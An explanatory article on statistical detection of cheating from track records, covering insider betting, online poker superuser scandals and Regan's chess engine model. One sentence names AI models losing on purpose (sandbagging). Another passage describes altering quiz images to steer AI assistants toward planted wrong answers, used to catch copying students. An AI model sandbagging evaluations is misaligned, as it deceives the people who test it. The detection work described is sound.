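# Judging from a track record whether an agent is automated, informed or cheating

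## What can a track record reveal about the agent behind it?

A track record is the log of an agent's decisions, with the circumstances, timing and outcome of each. Brokers keep one for every trader, online poker rooms and chess servers for every player, and companies that test AI models for every run. Investigators use these logs to infer things about the agent that nobody observed directly. Their statistical methods developed separately in finance, games, sport and computer security, but share most of their logic.

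A track record may reveal five hidden properties of an agent. An informed agent makes choices that depend on facts it is not supposed to have, like a trader who hears of a merger before the announcement. An automated agent is software that other people assume is human. A helped agent gets forbidden assistance, for instance from a chess program during a game. Colluding agents secretly cooperate when they are supposed to act independently. Some agents lose on purpose, which researchers who evaluate AI call sandbagging.

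All of these have innocent alternatives, which in nearly every case include luck and skill. The trader who bought before the merger may have guessed, or may have studied the industry and judged well. When an agent seems to lose on purpose, the alternatives are bad luck and lack of ability. Luck is much easier to account for than skill, because probability theory describes it exactly, while there is no comparable theory of how good an honest expert can be.

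### Luck as a null model

An investigator who wants to know whether luck could have produced a record starts with a null model, which describes how an honest agent would behave precisely enough to give probabilities for the record. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter for American judges, takes an example from the 1968 trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock. The court clerk had selected a panel of 350 potential jurors, only 102 of them women. The null model is a random draw of 350 people from a population that is half female, which gives 175 women on average. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here that means a difference of 73 or more from the average in either direction, and the p-value is about 4 in a quadrillion. With 155 women on the panel, it would have been about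 0.04.

A z-score expresses the same gap in standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For the Spock panel, one standard deviation is about 9.35 women, so the panel is nearly eight standard deviations below expectation. According to Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, chance alone produces a z-score of at least 2 about once in 44 tries, at least 3 once in 741, and at least 4 once in 31,574.

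A p-value is calculated by assuming that the results were due to luck, so it cannot also give the probability that they were. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean a 4% probability that luck was at work, as Wasserstein and Lazar explained on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*.

Sometimes no standard formula gives the probabilities, as when a trader chooses what to bet on, when, and how much. A randomisation test instead shuffles part of the real record many times and counts how often the shuffled versions do as well as the real one. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes one that Gomez-Cram and colleagues ran on Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events. They kept each account's events, stakes, prices and timing, randomised only which side the account took in each event, and computed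 the profit, repeating this 10,000 times per account. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled histories match or exceed the real profit, the account counts as skilled. The test treats everything left unshuffled as given, including the account's choice of which events to bet on.

### A bettor who wins 65 of 100

Suppose a bettor places 100 even-money bets and wins 65. If each bet were a fair coin flip, the expected number of wins would be 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The z-score is therefore (65 − 50) / 5 = 3.0, and the exact probability of 65 or more wins by luck is about 0.0018. Regan, who examines chess games for signs of computer help, reports his first-pass results on the same scale of 100 coin flips, where a score of 65 is only an "amber alert".

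The arithmetic assumes that the bets are independent. If they came in twenty groups of five that win or lose together (five bets on the same match, say), the bettor won 13 of 20 groups, and a result at least that good happens by chance about 13% of the time. An investigator who wrongly assumes independence can therefore mistake an ordinary month for a suspicious one.

A p-value involves one hypothesis only. A likelihood ratio compares two, and is the number of times more probable the record is under one than under the other. Take a skilled bettor who wins 60% of the time in the long run, against a coin-flipper:

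(0.6 / 0.5)^65 × (0.4 / 0.5)^35 ≈ 57

So the record is 57 times more probable from the skilled bettor, which is strong evidence against luck. Now take an insider who hears about injuries before the public does and wins 70% of the time. Against the skilled bettor the ratio is

(0.7 / 0.6)^65 × (0.3 / 0.4)^35 ≈ 0.95

The record fits an insider no better than it fits a skilled bettor, and if anything slightly worse. Ruling out luck has therefore not helped the investigator show that the bettor had private information. A longer record would distinguish a 60% win rate from a 70% one, but it would not distinguish skill from inside information, because an exceptional handicapper might win 70% of bets and an insider with poor sources might win 60%.

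To get from a likelihood ratio to a verdict, one also needs the base rate, the share of all agents examined who really have the hidden property. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The University of Dundee's *5.9 Doping posterior odds*, a teaching page on evidence, works through an example of a drug test. If 2% of athletes dope, the prior odds of doping are 1 to 49. A doper is 19 times more likely than a clean athlete to test positive. The posterior odds are therefore 19 to 49, so an athlete who tests positive has only about a 28% chance of having dope in the blood.

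The same calculation works for the bettor. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 bettors, 950 pick bets by coin flip, 45 are skilled and 5 are insiders.

| Kind of bettor | Number in 1,000 | Relative probability of 65 wins | Product | Share of such records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper (50%) | 950 | 1 | 950 | 25% |
| Skilled (60%) | 45 | 57 | 2,565 | 68% |
| Insider (70%) | 5 | 54 | 270 | 7% |

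Luck still accounts for a quarter of these records, despite the p-value of 0.0018. The odds of skill against private information were 9 to 1 before anyone looked at the wins, and are about 9.5 to 1 afterwards. (Testing all thousand bettors at once creates further trouble, since some coin-flippers will do this well.)

Ruling out luck also failed to prove guilt in *Mapes Casino v. Maryland Casualty*, a 1968 American case that Kaye and Stern recount. The casino wanted its insurer to pay for thefts by employees. Over 18 months it had kept 6% of the money at its craps tables, where 20% was normal, and chance could not explain the shortfall. The court accepted that something was wrong at the tables but not that the accused employees were responsible. Cheating by players, dealers working with players, or the house skimming money before the count would all have produced the same figures.

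The null model was secure in that case because dice have known odds, but models of honest people are less reliable. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) altered the pictures in multiple-choice questions to steer AI assistants towards a particular wrong answer, and calculated how well a 20-question assignment would expose students who copy from an assistant. The null model is the probability that an honest student picks each planted answer unaided. With teachers' estimates of that probability, the test catches at least 95% of copiers and flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students, for a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,300. When they instead assumed that honest students might pick the planted answer half the time, false positives rose to about one in fifty and the ratio fell to around 46. If 1% of students copy, a flagged student has a 93% chance of having copied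 under the first assumption and about a 32% chance under the second. The second assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but the example shows how much the verdict can depend on somebody's opinion of what honest people do.

### How long the record has to be

The power of a test is the probability that it flags an agent who has the hidden property. Suppose an investigator flags anyone with 59 or more wins in 100, which a coin-flipper achieves a little under 5% of the time. This test catches about 62% of bettors whose true win rate is 60%, but only about 10% of those whose rate is 52%. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence against a small edge.

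The number of decisions needed for a given power is roughly

n ≈ ((z for the false-positive rate + z for power) × standard deviation ÷ edge)²

Here the edge is the average advantage per decision, and the standard deviation is that of a single decision. Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a handout from the Swedish technical university, gives the two-sided version. For even-money bets the standard deviation is 0.5, and 80% power requires the following:

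| True win rate | Bets needed, 5% false positives | Bets needed, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 155 | 386 |
| 55% | 618 | 1,546 |
| 52% | 3,864 | 9,662 |
| 51% | 15,457 | 38,648 |

Halving an agent's edge quadruples the length of the record needed to detect it. A cheat who settles for a small advantage can therefore go undetected for a very long time, at least if the investigator counts only wins.

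Luck obscures more in a poker record than in a series of coin flips, because the amounts won and lost vary so much from hand to hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, note that matches between humans and programs have run for days and ended with a substantial margin without showing statistically which side was better. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, studied 456 million observations of a player playing a hand online. They ranked everyone with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and followed those who kept playing for another six. Weighted by hands played, the top tenth won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands in the first period and 5.1 in the second (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). The bottom tenth lost 36.1 and then 5.9. Most of the original gap was luck and disappeared, but some of it persisted, and in simulations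 skill began to outweigh chance at about 1,500 hands. A persistent advantage is a good sign of something other than luck, though a player who could see the other players' cards would have one too.

The best and worst win rates in that database belonged to people who had played one or two hands. One large win is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose a contract costs ten cents and pays a dollar if some event occurs. If the price is fair, an ignorant buyer wins one time in ten, while an insider who knows the outcome wins every time. A win therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 in favor of the buyer being an insider, whether the buyer staked five dollars or half a million. If one such buyer in a thousand is an insider, the odds after a win are still about 100 to 1 against this buyer being one. Analysts of prediction markets therefore need separate tests for accounts that bet only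 once.

One big bet can also hide the evidence in a long record if the record is judged by total profit. Suppose someone makes 99 even-money bets of $10 and one of $10,000. Under pure luck, the total profit has a standard deviation of about $10,000, nearly all of it from the large bet. Winning all hundred bets would make $10,990, a z-score of only 1.1, whereas counting wins would give the same record a z-score of 10. When investigators rank suspects by profit, the order therefore often depends mostly on each suspect's luckiest bet.

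### Outcomes, decisions and manner

Wins and profits are evidence from outcomes. A record usually contains two other kinds, and most of the successful methods rely on them.

One is evidence from decisions, judged against what the agent could know at the time. Suppose a poker player has an 80% chance of winning a $100 pot with one card to come. The decision that led there was worth $80, whichever card falls. A luck correction credits the player accordingly:

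adjusted result = winnings − (value after the card that came − average value over the cards that could have come)

If the player loses, this gives 0 − (0 − 80) = 80, and if the player wins, 100 − (100 − 80) = 80, so luck no longer affects the result. Over a whole hand, one subtracts such a term for every card. The terms average zero, so the correction favours nobody even when the estimates of value are poor. The method of Burch and colleagues extends this to the random choices of players whose strategy is known, and can cut the number of hands needed by a factor of more than ten. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recalls that the program Pluribus lost money overall in its match against human professionals, but that the results, corrected by this method, still showed it to be superhuman.

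The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the value estimates before seeing the data. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this by tuning the estimates to the results of 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match. They could then "prove" that the same player was a winner and a loser, each with a p-value below 10^-200. Anyone who uses a model to accuse a player should be able to show that the model was fixed before they saw the data.

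Corrected winnings still measure only how well somebody plays, so high winnings could reflect skill rather than cheating. A sharper test is whether the agent's choices vary with facts that were hidden from it. Once the analyst accounts for everything an honest player could see, including opponents' bets, the player's folds and calls should have no further connection to opponents' face-down cards, however skilled the player is. The test is harder to apply to a stock trader, because no log contains everything a trader could have read, heard or worked out, whereas a poker site logs nearly everything a player could have seen.

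The other kind of evidence is how the agent acts, which covers the timing and size of its decisions and the physical input behind them. This matters most for automated agents, because a program's results may look no different from an average human's. Regan mentions that chess platforms collect data on clicks, the timing of moves and changes of window focus. The outcome of the half-million-dollar bet on the ten-cent contract added no evidence, but its size did, because few people without information risk so much on a long shot. An investigator who knows how few can estimate how strong that evidence is.

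Different kinds of evidence can add up quickly. When the quality of a player's moves gives one z-score and the interface data gives another, Regan combines them with equal weights as (z₁ + z₂) / √2, assuming the two are independent for honest players. Two scores of 3.5 make 4.95, which chance would produce about once in 2.7 million tries. The independence assumption again needs checking, because an honest player who has prepared an opening at home will play it both unusually well and unusually fast.

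## How is a card player who can see hidden cards caught?

Because its logs are so complete, online poker is the best place to test whether choices vary with hidden facts. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player receives two face-down "hole" cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages, called the flop, the turn and the river, and the players bet before the flop and after each stage. An honest player has only their own cards, the shared cards and the betting to go on. Therefore:

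P(action | own cards, public information, opponents' hidden cards) = P(action | own cards, public information)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. It holds for players of any skill, including a poker bot that sees only its own cards, but it fails for partners who secretly share their cards.

### The test in a three-card game

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve exactly. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (Metzner and Zwillinger, 2020) gives the rules and the optimal strategies. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put in $1 and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 can bet $1 or check (pass). If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check or bet $1, and player 1 must call or fold if player 2 bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

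Suppose player 2 has the queen and player 1 bets. Player 1 must have the king, or the jack and be bluffing. In one version of optimal play, player 1 bets every king and one jack in three, and player 2 calls with the queen a third of the time. An honest player 2 calls at that rate whichever card player 1 holds. A player 2 who has peeked at the face-down card calls against every jack and folds against every king. Over 90 deals, the averages are as follows:

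| Player 1's card | Bets faced by player 2's queen | Calls if honest | Calls if peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Jack | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

All five of the peeker's calls in 20 hands came against the five jacks. If the calls had no connection with the hidden card, the probability of this would be 1 in 15,504, because there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 hands out of 20. The number of calls alone would not expose the peeker, since an honest player calls about 7 times in 20. This method is a randomisation test that shuffles the hidden cards, and the investigator does not need to know how often an honest player should call.

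The same cheat would take much longer to detect from winnings. Against an unsuspecting opponent, a peeking player 2 can average 2/9 of a dollar per deal, compared with 1/18 in an honest game. Over 90 deals the extra profit averages $15, but luck has a standard deviation of about $13, so the z-score is only about 1.2. It would take more than 900 deals for the winnings to provide evidence as strong as those 20 calls and folds. If the opponent knows about the peeking and adapts, Metzner and Zwillinger calculate that player 2's profit drops to 1/9 of a dollar per deal, so the winnings are even less informative.

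An investigator who compared how often player 2 folds against each hidden card, without checking whether player 1 had bet, would accuse an honest player. An honest player 2 with a queen folds in 67% of all deals in which player 1 has the king, but in only 22% of those in which player 1 has the jack, because player 1 bets kings more often.

Hold'em has so many possible situations that few recur exactly, so in practice an investigator must group similar decisions or use a model of how people play. The investigator also needs to know the hidden cards. The poker site has all of them, but a player sees only their own and any that opponents show at the end of a hand. Still, the victims of a cheat know their own cards, and can notice that an opponent always seems to act as if they could see those cards.

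### Absolute Poker and UltimateBet

In August 2007 the professional player Todd Witteles played against an account called Greycat on the site Absolute Poker and lost $15,000 to it. Greycat made unusually big bets with weak hands, and Witteles took it for a bad player on a lucky run, according to *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), a Washington Post investigation published by HeraldNet. A few weeks later an account called Potripper won a tournament on the same site, taking all 20 hands of the final against Marco Johnson. An aggressive player facing a single opponent can win well over half the hands, because the opponent often folds. Someone who wins 70% of hands has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of winning 20 in a row, compared with about one in a million if each hand were a coin flip, so such a streak is not that strange on a site that runs a lot of tournaments.

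The betting on the river was better evidence. No more cards are coming, so a player who can see the opponent's hand knows who is ahead. Such a player raises with the better hand, folds or bluffs with the worse one, and has little reason to call. Wikipedia's *User:SmartGuy/Sandbox*, a user's timeline of the affair, quotes forum posters who pointed out that the suspicious accounts always raised or folded on the river. Michael Josem, an Australian player, explained the pattern with the river aggression factor, which is the number of bets and raises divided by the number of calls. His own was 1.9. One suspicious account's was infinite because the tracking software had recorded no calls.

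For a player with a factor of 1.9, about a third of these actions are calls, so the probability of 24 in a row without a call is about 1 in 26,000. For a very aggressive player with a factor of 9, the probability is about 8%. A lack of calls could therefore reflect an extreme style, but style does not explain why the accounts kept raising against weaker hands and folding against stronger ones. The Kuhn poker test is meant to detect this dependence on the opponent's cards.

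Absolute Poker replied that it had reviewed every hand and that the account had called on the river several times. This defence was weaker than it sounds, because Josem had already noted that even a cheat can only call when an opponent bets everything with a worse hand. Card Player's *Possible Absolute Poker Security Breach Investigated* describes a call of this kind by Potripper against Johnson. Johnson had bet everything as a bluff with nothing better than a nine, and Potripper called with nothing better than a ten, which would have lost to almost any other hand.

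The win rates were also extraordinary, although judging how unlikely they were depends more on assumptions. An account called Doubledrag won 483 big blinds per 100 hands over 201 hands. Josem estimated that the best players in the world might win 8 to 10. If luck has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, Doubledrag's result was 6.7 standard deviations above what such a player would average. But Doubledrag played a far larger share of its hands than sensible players do, and bet them aggressively, which makes results vary more. If the standard deviation was 300, the result was only 2.2 standard deviations above.

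A spreadsheet from Absolute Poker settled the matter. Johnson had asked the company for a record of the final hands, but it sent him 65,536 lines covering the first 94 hands of the tournament, with everybody's hole cards and a list of who had been watching each table. Freakonomics' *The Absolute Poker Cheating Scandal Blown Wide Open* recounts that players found an observer who had joined Potripper's table at the third hand and stayed. Potripper folded the first two hands, then did not fold before the flop for 20 minutes, until a hand in which an opponent held a pair of kings.

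Two folds at the start are unremarkable. The fold against kings is more suspicious, but with eight opponents at the table, at least one will have kings or aces in about 7% of deals. Even if a cheat would fold only to those hands, the timing of this fold is only about 14 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest player. The case against Potripper rested on many such decisions, and on the observer's internet address, which players traced to the company's servers.

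The company had insisted that nobody could see other players' hole cards. On October 19 it admitted a security breach, and soon afterwards it blamed a "high-ranking" consultant who had viewed the cards during play. The company refunded $1.6 million. The regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, concluded that one person had cheated under several names for six weeks.

In January 2008 players became suspicious of NioNio, an account on the sister site UltimateBet that had made $300,000 in 3,000 hands. Josem compared its win rate with those of 870 other accounts that had each played at least 2,500 hands. NioNio's win rate was ten standard deviations above their average, according to an MSNBC report reproduced in *UltimateBet Online Poker Cheat Scandal Blown Wide Open!* (2008). This comparison has an advantage over a calculation from theory, because the spread among the 870 accounts reflects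 how much win rates normally vary through luck and skill combined.

Josem likened the result to winning a one-in-a-million lottery four days in a row. That holds only if win rates follow the normal curve out to ten standard deviations, and 870 accounts are too few to show whether they do. Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, we can say only that at most 1% of accounts lie that far from the average. Accounts with many more hands than NioNio would also have had steadier win rates, which would exaggerate NioNio's score. I would not take the lottery figure literally, but the comparison with other accounts was ample reason to investigate.

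UltimateBet's owner confirmed the cheating in a May 2008 statement, printed in full in Card Player's *Owner of UltimateBet Confirms Security Breach* (2008). Investigators had found unauthorised code that showed hole cards during live play, and linked the accounts to people who had worked for the site's previous owners. The statement adds that the cheaters did not cheat in every session and repeatedly changed the names of some accounts, both of which make detection harder. The company eventually counted as many as 88 names. If NioNio had spread the same hands evenly over 16 unconnected names, each would have had a z-score of about 2.5, which plenty of honest accounts reach.

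### GGPoker

In December 2023, players on the Two Plus Two forum warned about Moneytaker69, an account on the site GGPoker. It had reportedly won an average of 90 big blinds per 100 hands over 8,900 hands, or 89 blocks of 100 hands. The uncertainty in that average, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of one block divided by √89. The standard deviation depends on the game and the player's style. About 100 big blinds is a reasonable assumption for no-limit hold'em, and the table also includes much higher values. The last column compares the account with a very strong player who wins 10 big blinds per 100 hands.

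| Standard deviation per 100 hands | Standard error | z-score against a break-even player | z-score against a very strong player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 150 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 26.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Assuming a very strong player instead of a break-even one hardly changes the result, because 10 is small next to 90. The assumed standard deviation matters more, but the result is still suspicious at 250. The record is more than forty times as long as Doubledrag's, so a wild playing style is a much less plausible explanation.

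According to Card Player's *Online Poker Site GGPoker Outlines 'Superuser' Breach*, GGPoker said the player had altered its Windows program and found that a feature for reacting to hands with a thumbs up or down leaked data. The player could use this data to work out their "all-in equity", the chance of winning if all the remaining cards were dealt with no more betting, but GGPoker said the player had never seen anybody's cards. GGPoker banned the account and confiscated $29,795.

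A player who knows the true chance of winning knows most of what matters about the opponents' cards. The test for hidden information still works on this player, and may even be easier. The investigator can check whether the player's actions depend on the true chance of winning, after accounting for the player's own cards and the public information. This takes far less data than checking whether they depend on the exact hidden cards, because the chance of winning is a single number, while an opponent might hold any of hundreds of hands.

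GGPoker disabled the feature on December 16, but the player had blocked updates to the altered program and kept collecting data on the flop and turn. An investigator looking for a sudden drop in results after that date might therefore have wrongly cleared the account.

### The accusations against Mike Postle

Mike Postle played in games that Stones Gambling Hall, a casino near Sacramento, broadcast online. Sensors read chips in the cards so that viewers could see everyone's hand, and the broadcast was delayed by half an hour to prevent cheating. In September 2019 Veronica Brill, who played in the games and commentated on them, publicly suggested that Postle was getting information about the other players' hands during play. Postle denied it.

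The Ringer's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Poker World* (2019) cites a forum user's count that Postle had won in 62 of 69 sessions and made over $250,000 in 277 hours. The average session therefore lasted about four hours, or 120 hands at perhaps 30 hands an hour. Over 120 hands, the standard deviation due to luck is about 110 big blinds. If an outstanding player won an average of 30 big blinds per 100 hands in these games, three times Josem's figure for the best online players, they would expect to win 36 big blinds per session and would finish ahead about 63% of the time. Their probability of winning at least 62 of 69 sessions would be about one in two million.

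This rough calculation is biased toward the accusers in one respect, because people counted Postle's sessions in response to his winning streak. According to *The Cheating Scandal That Ripped the Poker World Apart*, a 2020 report in *Wired* magazine, local professionals had a low opinion of Postle's poker until the summer of 2018, when the streak began. But even if he was selected from 10,000 outstanding players with one such stretch each, the chance that any of them would do this well is only about 0.5%. If the forum user's count is right, luck and ordinary skill are poor explanations.

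The win rate could not show where the advantage came from, so the accusers turned to individual hands. In the most famous hand, Postle had a queen and a jack, and the shared cards were 8, 9, jack and 4. Marle Cordeiro bet $600 into a pot of $760. Postle had to pay $600 for a chance at $1,360, which was worthwhile if he had at least a 31% chance of winning. Most experienced players would have continued with a pair of jacks and a possible straight. Postle folded. Cordeiro had a queen and a ten, which already made a straight, so Postle could at best have tied.

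One good fold proves very little. Brill's stronger point was that in nearly identical situations Postle called or raised when the opponent had the worse hand. This is an informal version of the conditional-independence test, but the accusers chose the hands, and a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Cheating at Professional Poker* rightly complained of cherry-picking. A proper test would fix a type of decision in advance, such as river bets that Postle faced with one pair, and include every instance.

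Postle's defence, that he was good at reading people, would have been hard to rule out even with a proper test. Players at a casino table can see their opponents' faces and hand movements, which the log does not record, and someone who read them brilliantly would also act as if they knew the hidden cards. Potripper and NioNio could not really use this defence, because online players have much less to read. Nor would it work for the games described in a 2025 American indictment, which Schneier on Security's *Rigged Poker Games* quotes. Prosecutors allege that shuffling machines in those games read the whole deck and worked out who would win. Decisions based on that information would depend on cards not yet dealt, which a player could not infer from anyone's expression.

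Watching Postle play without the card sensors could have separated the two explanations, because someone who reads people well should win at any table. The accusers alleged that he hardly ever played elsewhere and left as soon as the broadcast ended, which is suspicious but leaves no results to compare.

The casino said it had investigated and found no evidence of cheating, and nobody publicly demonstrated how Postle would have received the information. In October 2019 a group of players sued Postle and the casino for $30 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2020 because California law did not let the players recover poker losses, and most of them then settled with the casino. Postle sued a dozen critics and media companies for $330 million, but dropped the suit in April 2021. Courts ordered him to pay two of the defendants, including Brill, about $27,000 each in legal costs.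 Prosecutors never brought charges, and no court decided whether Postle had cheated.

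## How is computer help in chess told from strong play?

Both chess players see the whole board, so an investigator cannot check whether a player's moves depend on facts that an honest player would lack. A chess cheat gets advice from an engine, a program far stronger than any human, but a strong player often finds the same moves unaided. The investigator therefore has to estimate how often an honest player of a given strength would find them.

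A chess player's Elo rating is a public measure of strength, calculated from results. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the available points. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) notes that Magnus Carlsen was the only player rated above 2800 at the time, while the engine Stockfish 16 was rated 3544.

### Why agreement with an engine misleads

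The obvious statistic is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice, but this share rises only slowly with strength. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), a guide for tournament officials, gives an expected match rate of 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800. Perhaps a fifth of positions have a forced or obvious best move, which almost anyone finds.

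Because the range is so narrow, the positions can matter more than the player. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) reports that Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of moves, the most of anyone there, and Karpov on 49.9%, the fewest. Karpov's games were full of positions with several good moves, and Regan's model predicted a match rate of only 51.0% for him, against 56.8% for Tal. At a tournament in 2012, Le Quang Liem matched 69.1% and scored only 3.5 points out of 9. A rule that punished everyone above a fixed percentage would mostly punish people for the kind of games they played.

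Even at the world championship, accusers have mistaken a high rate of agreement with an engine for evidence of cheating. During the 2006 match, Veselin Topalov's team pointed out that Vladimir Kramnik had matched an engine on more than 80% of his moves in one game. Regan confirmed the figure, but found that many of the moves were forced and that Kramnik's agreement on the rest was normal (ChessBase, 2022).

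Selecting moves by thinking time can be just as misleading. In the 2024 Candidates tournaments, where the average rating was 2627, Regan found that players performed at a level well over 3000 on moves made within five seconds, but at only about 2200 on moves that took at least ten minutes. Presumably players move quickly when the best move is obvious and think for a long time when they are in trouble.

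### Regan's model

Regan's model uses the engine to judge how hard each position is. The engine gives every legal move a value in pawns, where +1.5 means the player is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a half. A move's loss, δ, is the best move's value minus that move's value. Apart from these values, the model contains almost no information about chess.

Two numbers describe the player. The sensitivity s is lower for players who notice small differences between moves, and the consistency c is higher for players who avoid large mistakes. The probability of playing move i is

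p_i = p_1^exp((δ_i / s)^c)

where p_1 is the probability of the best move. The probabilities of all the legal moves must sum to one, which determines p_1. Since p_1 is less than one, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so worse moves are less likely.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 pawns, and the player has s = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

| Move | Loss δ | (δ / s)^c | Power to which p_1 is raised | Probability |
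|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | e ≈ 2.72 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.4 | 2 | e² ≈ 7.39 | 0.04 |

No simple formula gives p_1, so a computer tries values until the three probabilities sum to one. A less sensitive player, with s = 0.2, would find the best move 57% of the time and play the worst one 10% of the time. If the second and third moves each lost three pawns instead, the original player would find the best move 98% of the time. A match in that position is almost no evidence of computer help, and the model automatically gives it almost no weight.

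Regan finds the s and c for a rating from games between players who both have roughly that rating. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan 2024) describes training on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, sorted into narrow rating bands from 1025 to 2825. He chooses the parameters so that the predicted number of engine matches and the predicted total loss agree with those players' actual totals. Newer versions of the model have a third parameter, for moves whose value changes as the engine searches deeper. This lets the model predict that a tempting mistake is more likely than the best move, which it does in about 15% of positions.

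### From probabilities to a z-score

The expected number of matches is the sum of p_1 over all the positions a player faced. If the moves were independent, the variance would be the sum of p_1(1 − p_1), and the standard deviation σ its square root. Then

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / σ

Suppose a player has 200 relevant moves left from a nine-game tournament after the analyst removes memorised openings. The model predicts 110 matches with a standard deviation of 7, and the player has 138. The z-score is 28 / 7 = 4.0.

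But the moves are not independent. A player who finds the first move of a combination will usually find the second, and one who misunderstands a position may go wrong several times in a row. This makes unusually high and low totals more common. Regan measures the effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of games from the training data and checking how widely their scores vary. In 2022, he reported that correcting for it lowers z by 10–15%. In the example, σ might rise from 7 to 8, which lowers the z-score from 4 to 3.5. Chance produces a z-score of at least 3.5 about seven times as often as one of at least 4.

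Regan computes a similar score for the total loss, which can be more informative. In 2012 Cyril Marzolo confessed to helping the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller on most moves of four games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. Feller denied cheating. On those 71 moves, the model predicted a match rate of 60.1%, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The actual rate was 71.8%, for a z-score of only 2.18, which about one honest player in 70 would reach. Regan mentions a rumour that the help came from a different engine than the one he used for the comparison. Engines often rank different good moves first, but they mostly rate the same moves as bad. The score for total loss, which should therefore depend less on the choice of engine, was 3.37.

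The model usually starts from a player's rating, but it can also estimate a rating from the player's moves. The analyst fits s and c to the moves and finds the rating that usually goes with those values. This estimate is called an Intrinsic Performance Rating. It was 3240 for the four Feller games covered by the confession and 2547 for his other five games in the event.

Performance ratings describe the quality of a player's moves better than match rates do, but they are imprecise. For Montreal, Regan's later analysis gives Karpov 2625 ± 155 and Tal 2730 ± 185, so it cannot show which of them played better. High ratings also occur in short events without suspicion of cheating. Carlsen had 2983 at London in 2011, and Hou Yifan, the women's world champion, had 2971 in a match that year.

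### How high a score is high enough?

In 2013, Regan proposed three uses for the z-score. Officials could treat a score of 3 as a reason to watch a player more closely during a tournament, or as support for other evidence, such as a witness who saw the player signalling. To convict a player without other evidence, he wanted a score above 5, or "maybe 4.75 or 4.5". The international chess federation, FIDE, now accepts a score of 2.5 when there is evidence from the playing hall.

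Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online. The table combines the higher estimate for each setting with how often honest players get high scores. It generously assumes that every cheat exceeds the threshold.

| z-score at least | Honest players who reach it | Odds of cheating, in person | Odds of cheating, online |
|---|---|---|---|
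| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 to 7 | 15 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 6 to 1 | 640 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 700 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |

Regan thinks a conviction needs odds between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. On these assumptions, a score of 4 is enough online but not in person. Notable events also produce about 100,000 performances a year, so about three honest players a year should reach 4, and one should reach 5 about every 35 years.

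If only a tenth of cheats exceed the threshold, all the odds in the table fall by a factor of ten, and the online odds at a score of 4 become 64 to 1. Regan disagrees. He argues that when a test is less sensitive, a brilliant honest player is also less likely to get a high score. That is hard to reconcile with his requirement that honest players' scores follow the bell curve, which determines what share of them exceed 4. The online odds also depend on a disputed base rate. Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) estimated that fewer than 0.14% of the site's players ever cheat. At that rate, even a test that caught every cheat would give odds of only about 44 to 1 at a score of 4.

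Other evidence can make up for a lower score if it is both rare among honest players and relevant to cheating. Very few honest players carry a phone during a game, so a phone together with a score of 2.5 is strong evidence of cheating. Green sneakers are also rare, but Regan says counting them would be selection bias. Almost every player has something unusual about them if one looks afterwards.

A quicker screen comes before the full test. It compares how often a player's moves match the engine's, and how much value they lose, with the averages for the player's rating, and puts the result on the scale of 100 coin flips. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s got a 75 on this screen, nominally five standard deviations above average, while scoring 4 out of 9. The full test takes hours per game because it evaluates the particular positions. According to Regan, its most common result is that the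 player faced unusually forcing positions, and the score often falls back into the normal range.

FIDE had never punished a player on statistics alone as of 2022, its managing director told Time.

### Help on a few moves per game

A strong player does not need an engine's help on every move. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the benefit by having two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, play each other a million times under each set of rules. A full-strength copy, rated 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves. White's average score, counting a draw as half a point, was as follows:

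| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves, at random times | 0.585 |
| One move, at a well-chosen time | 0.705 |
| Two moves, at well-chosen times | 0.822 |

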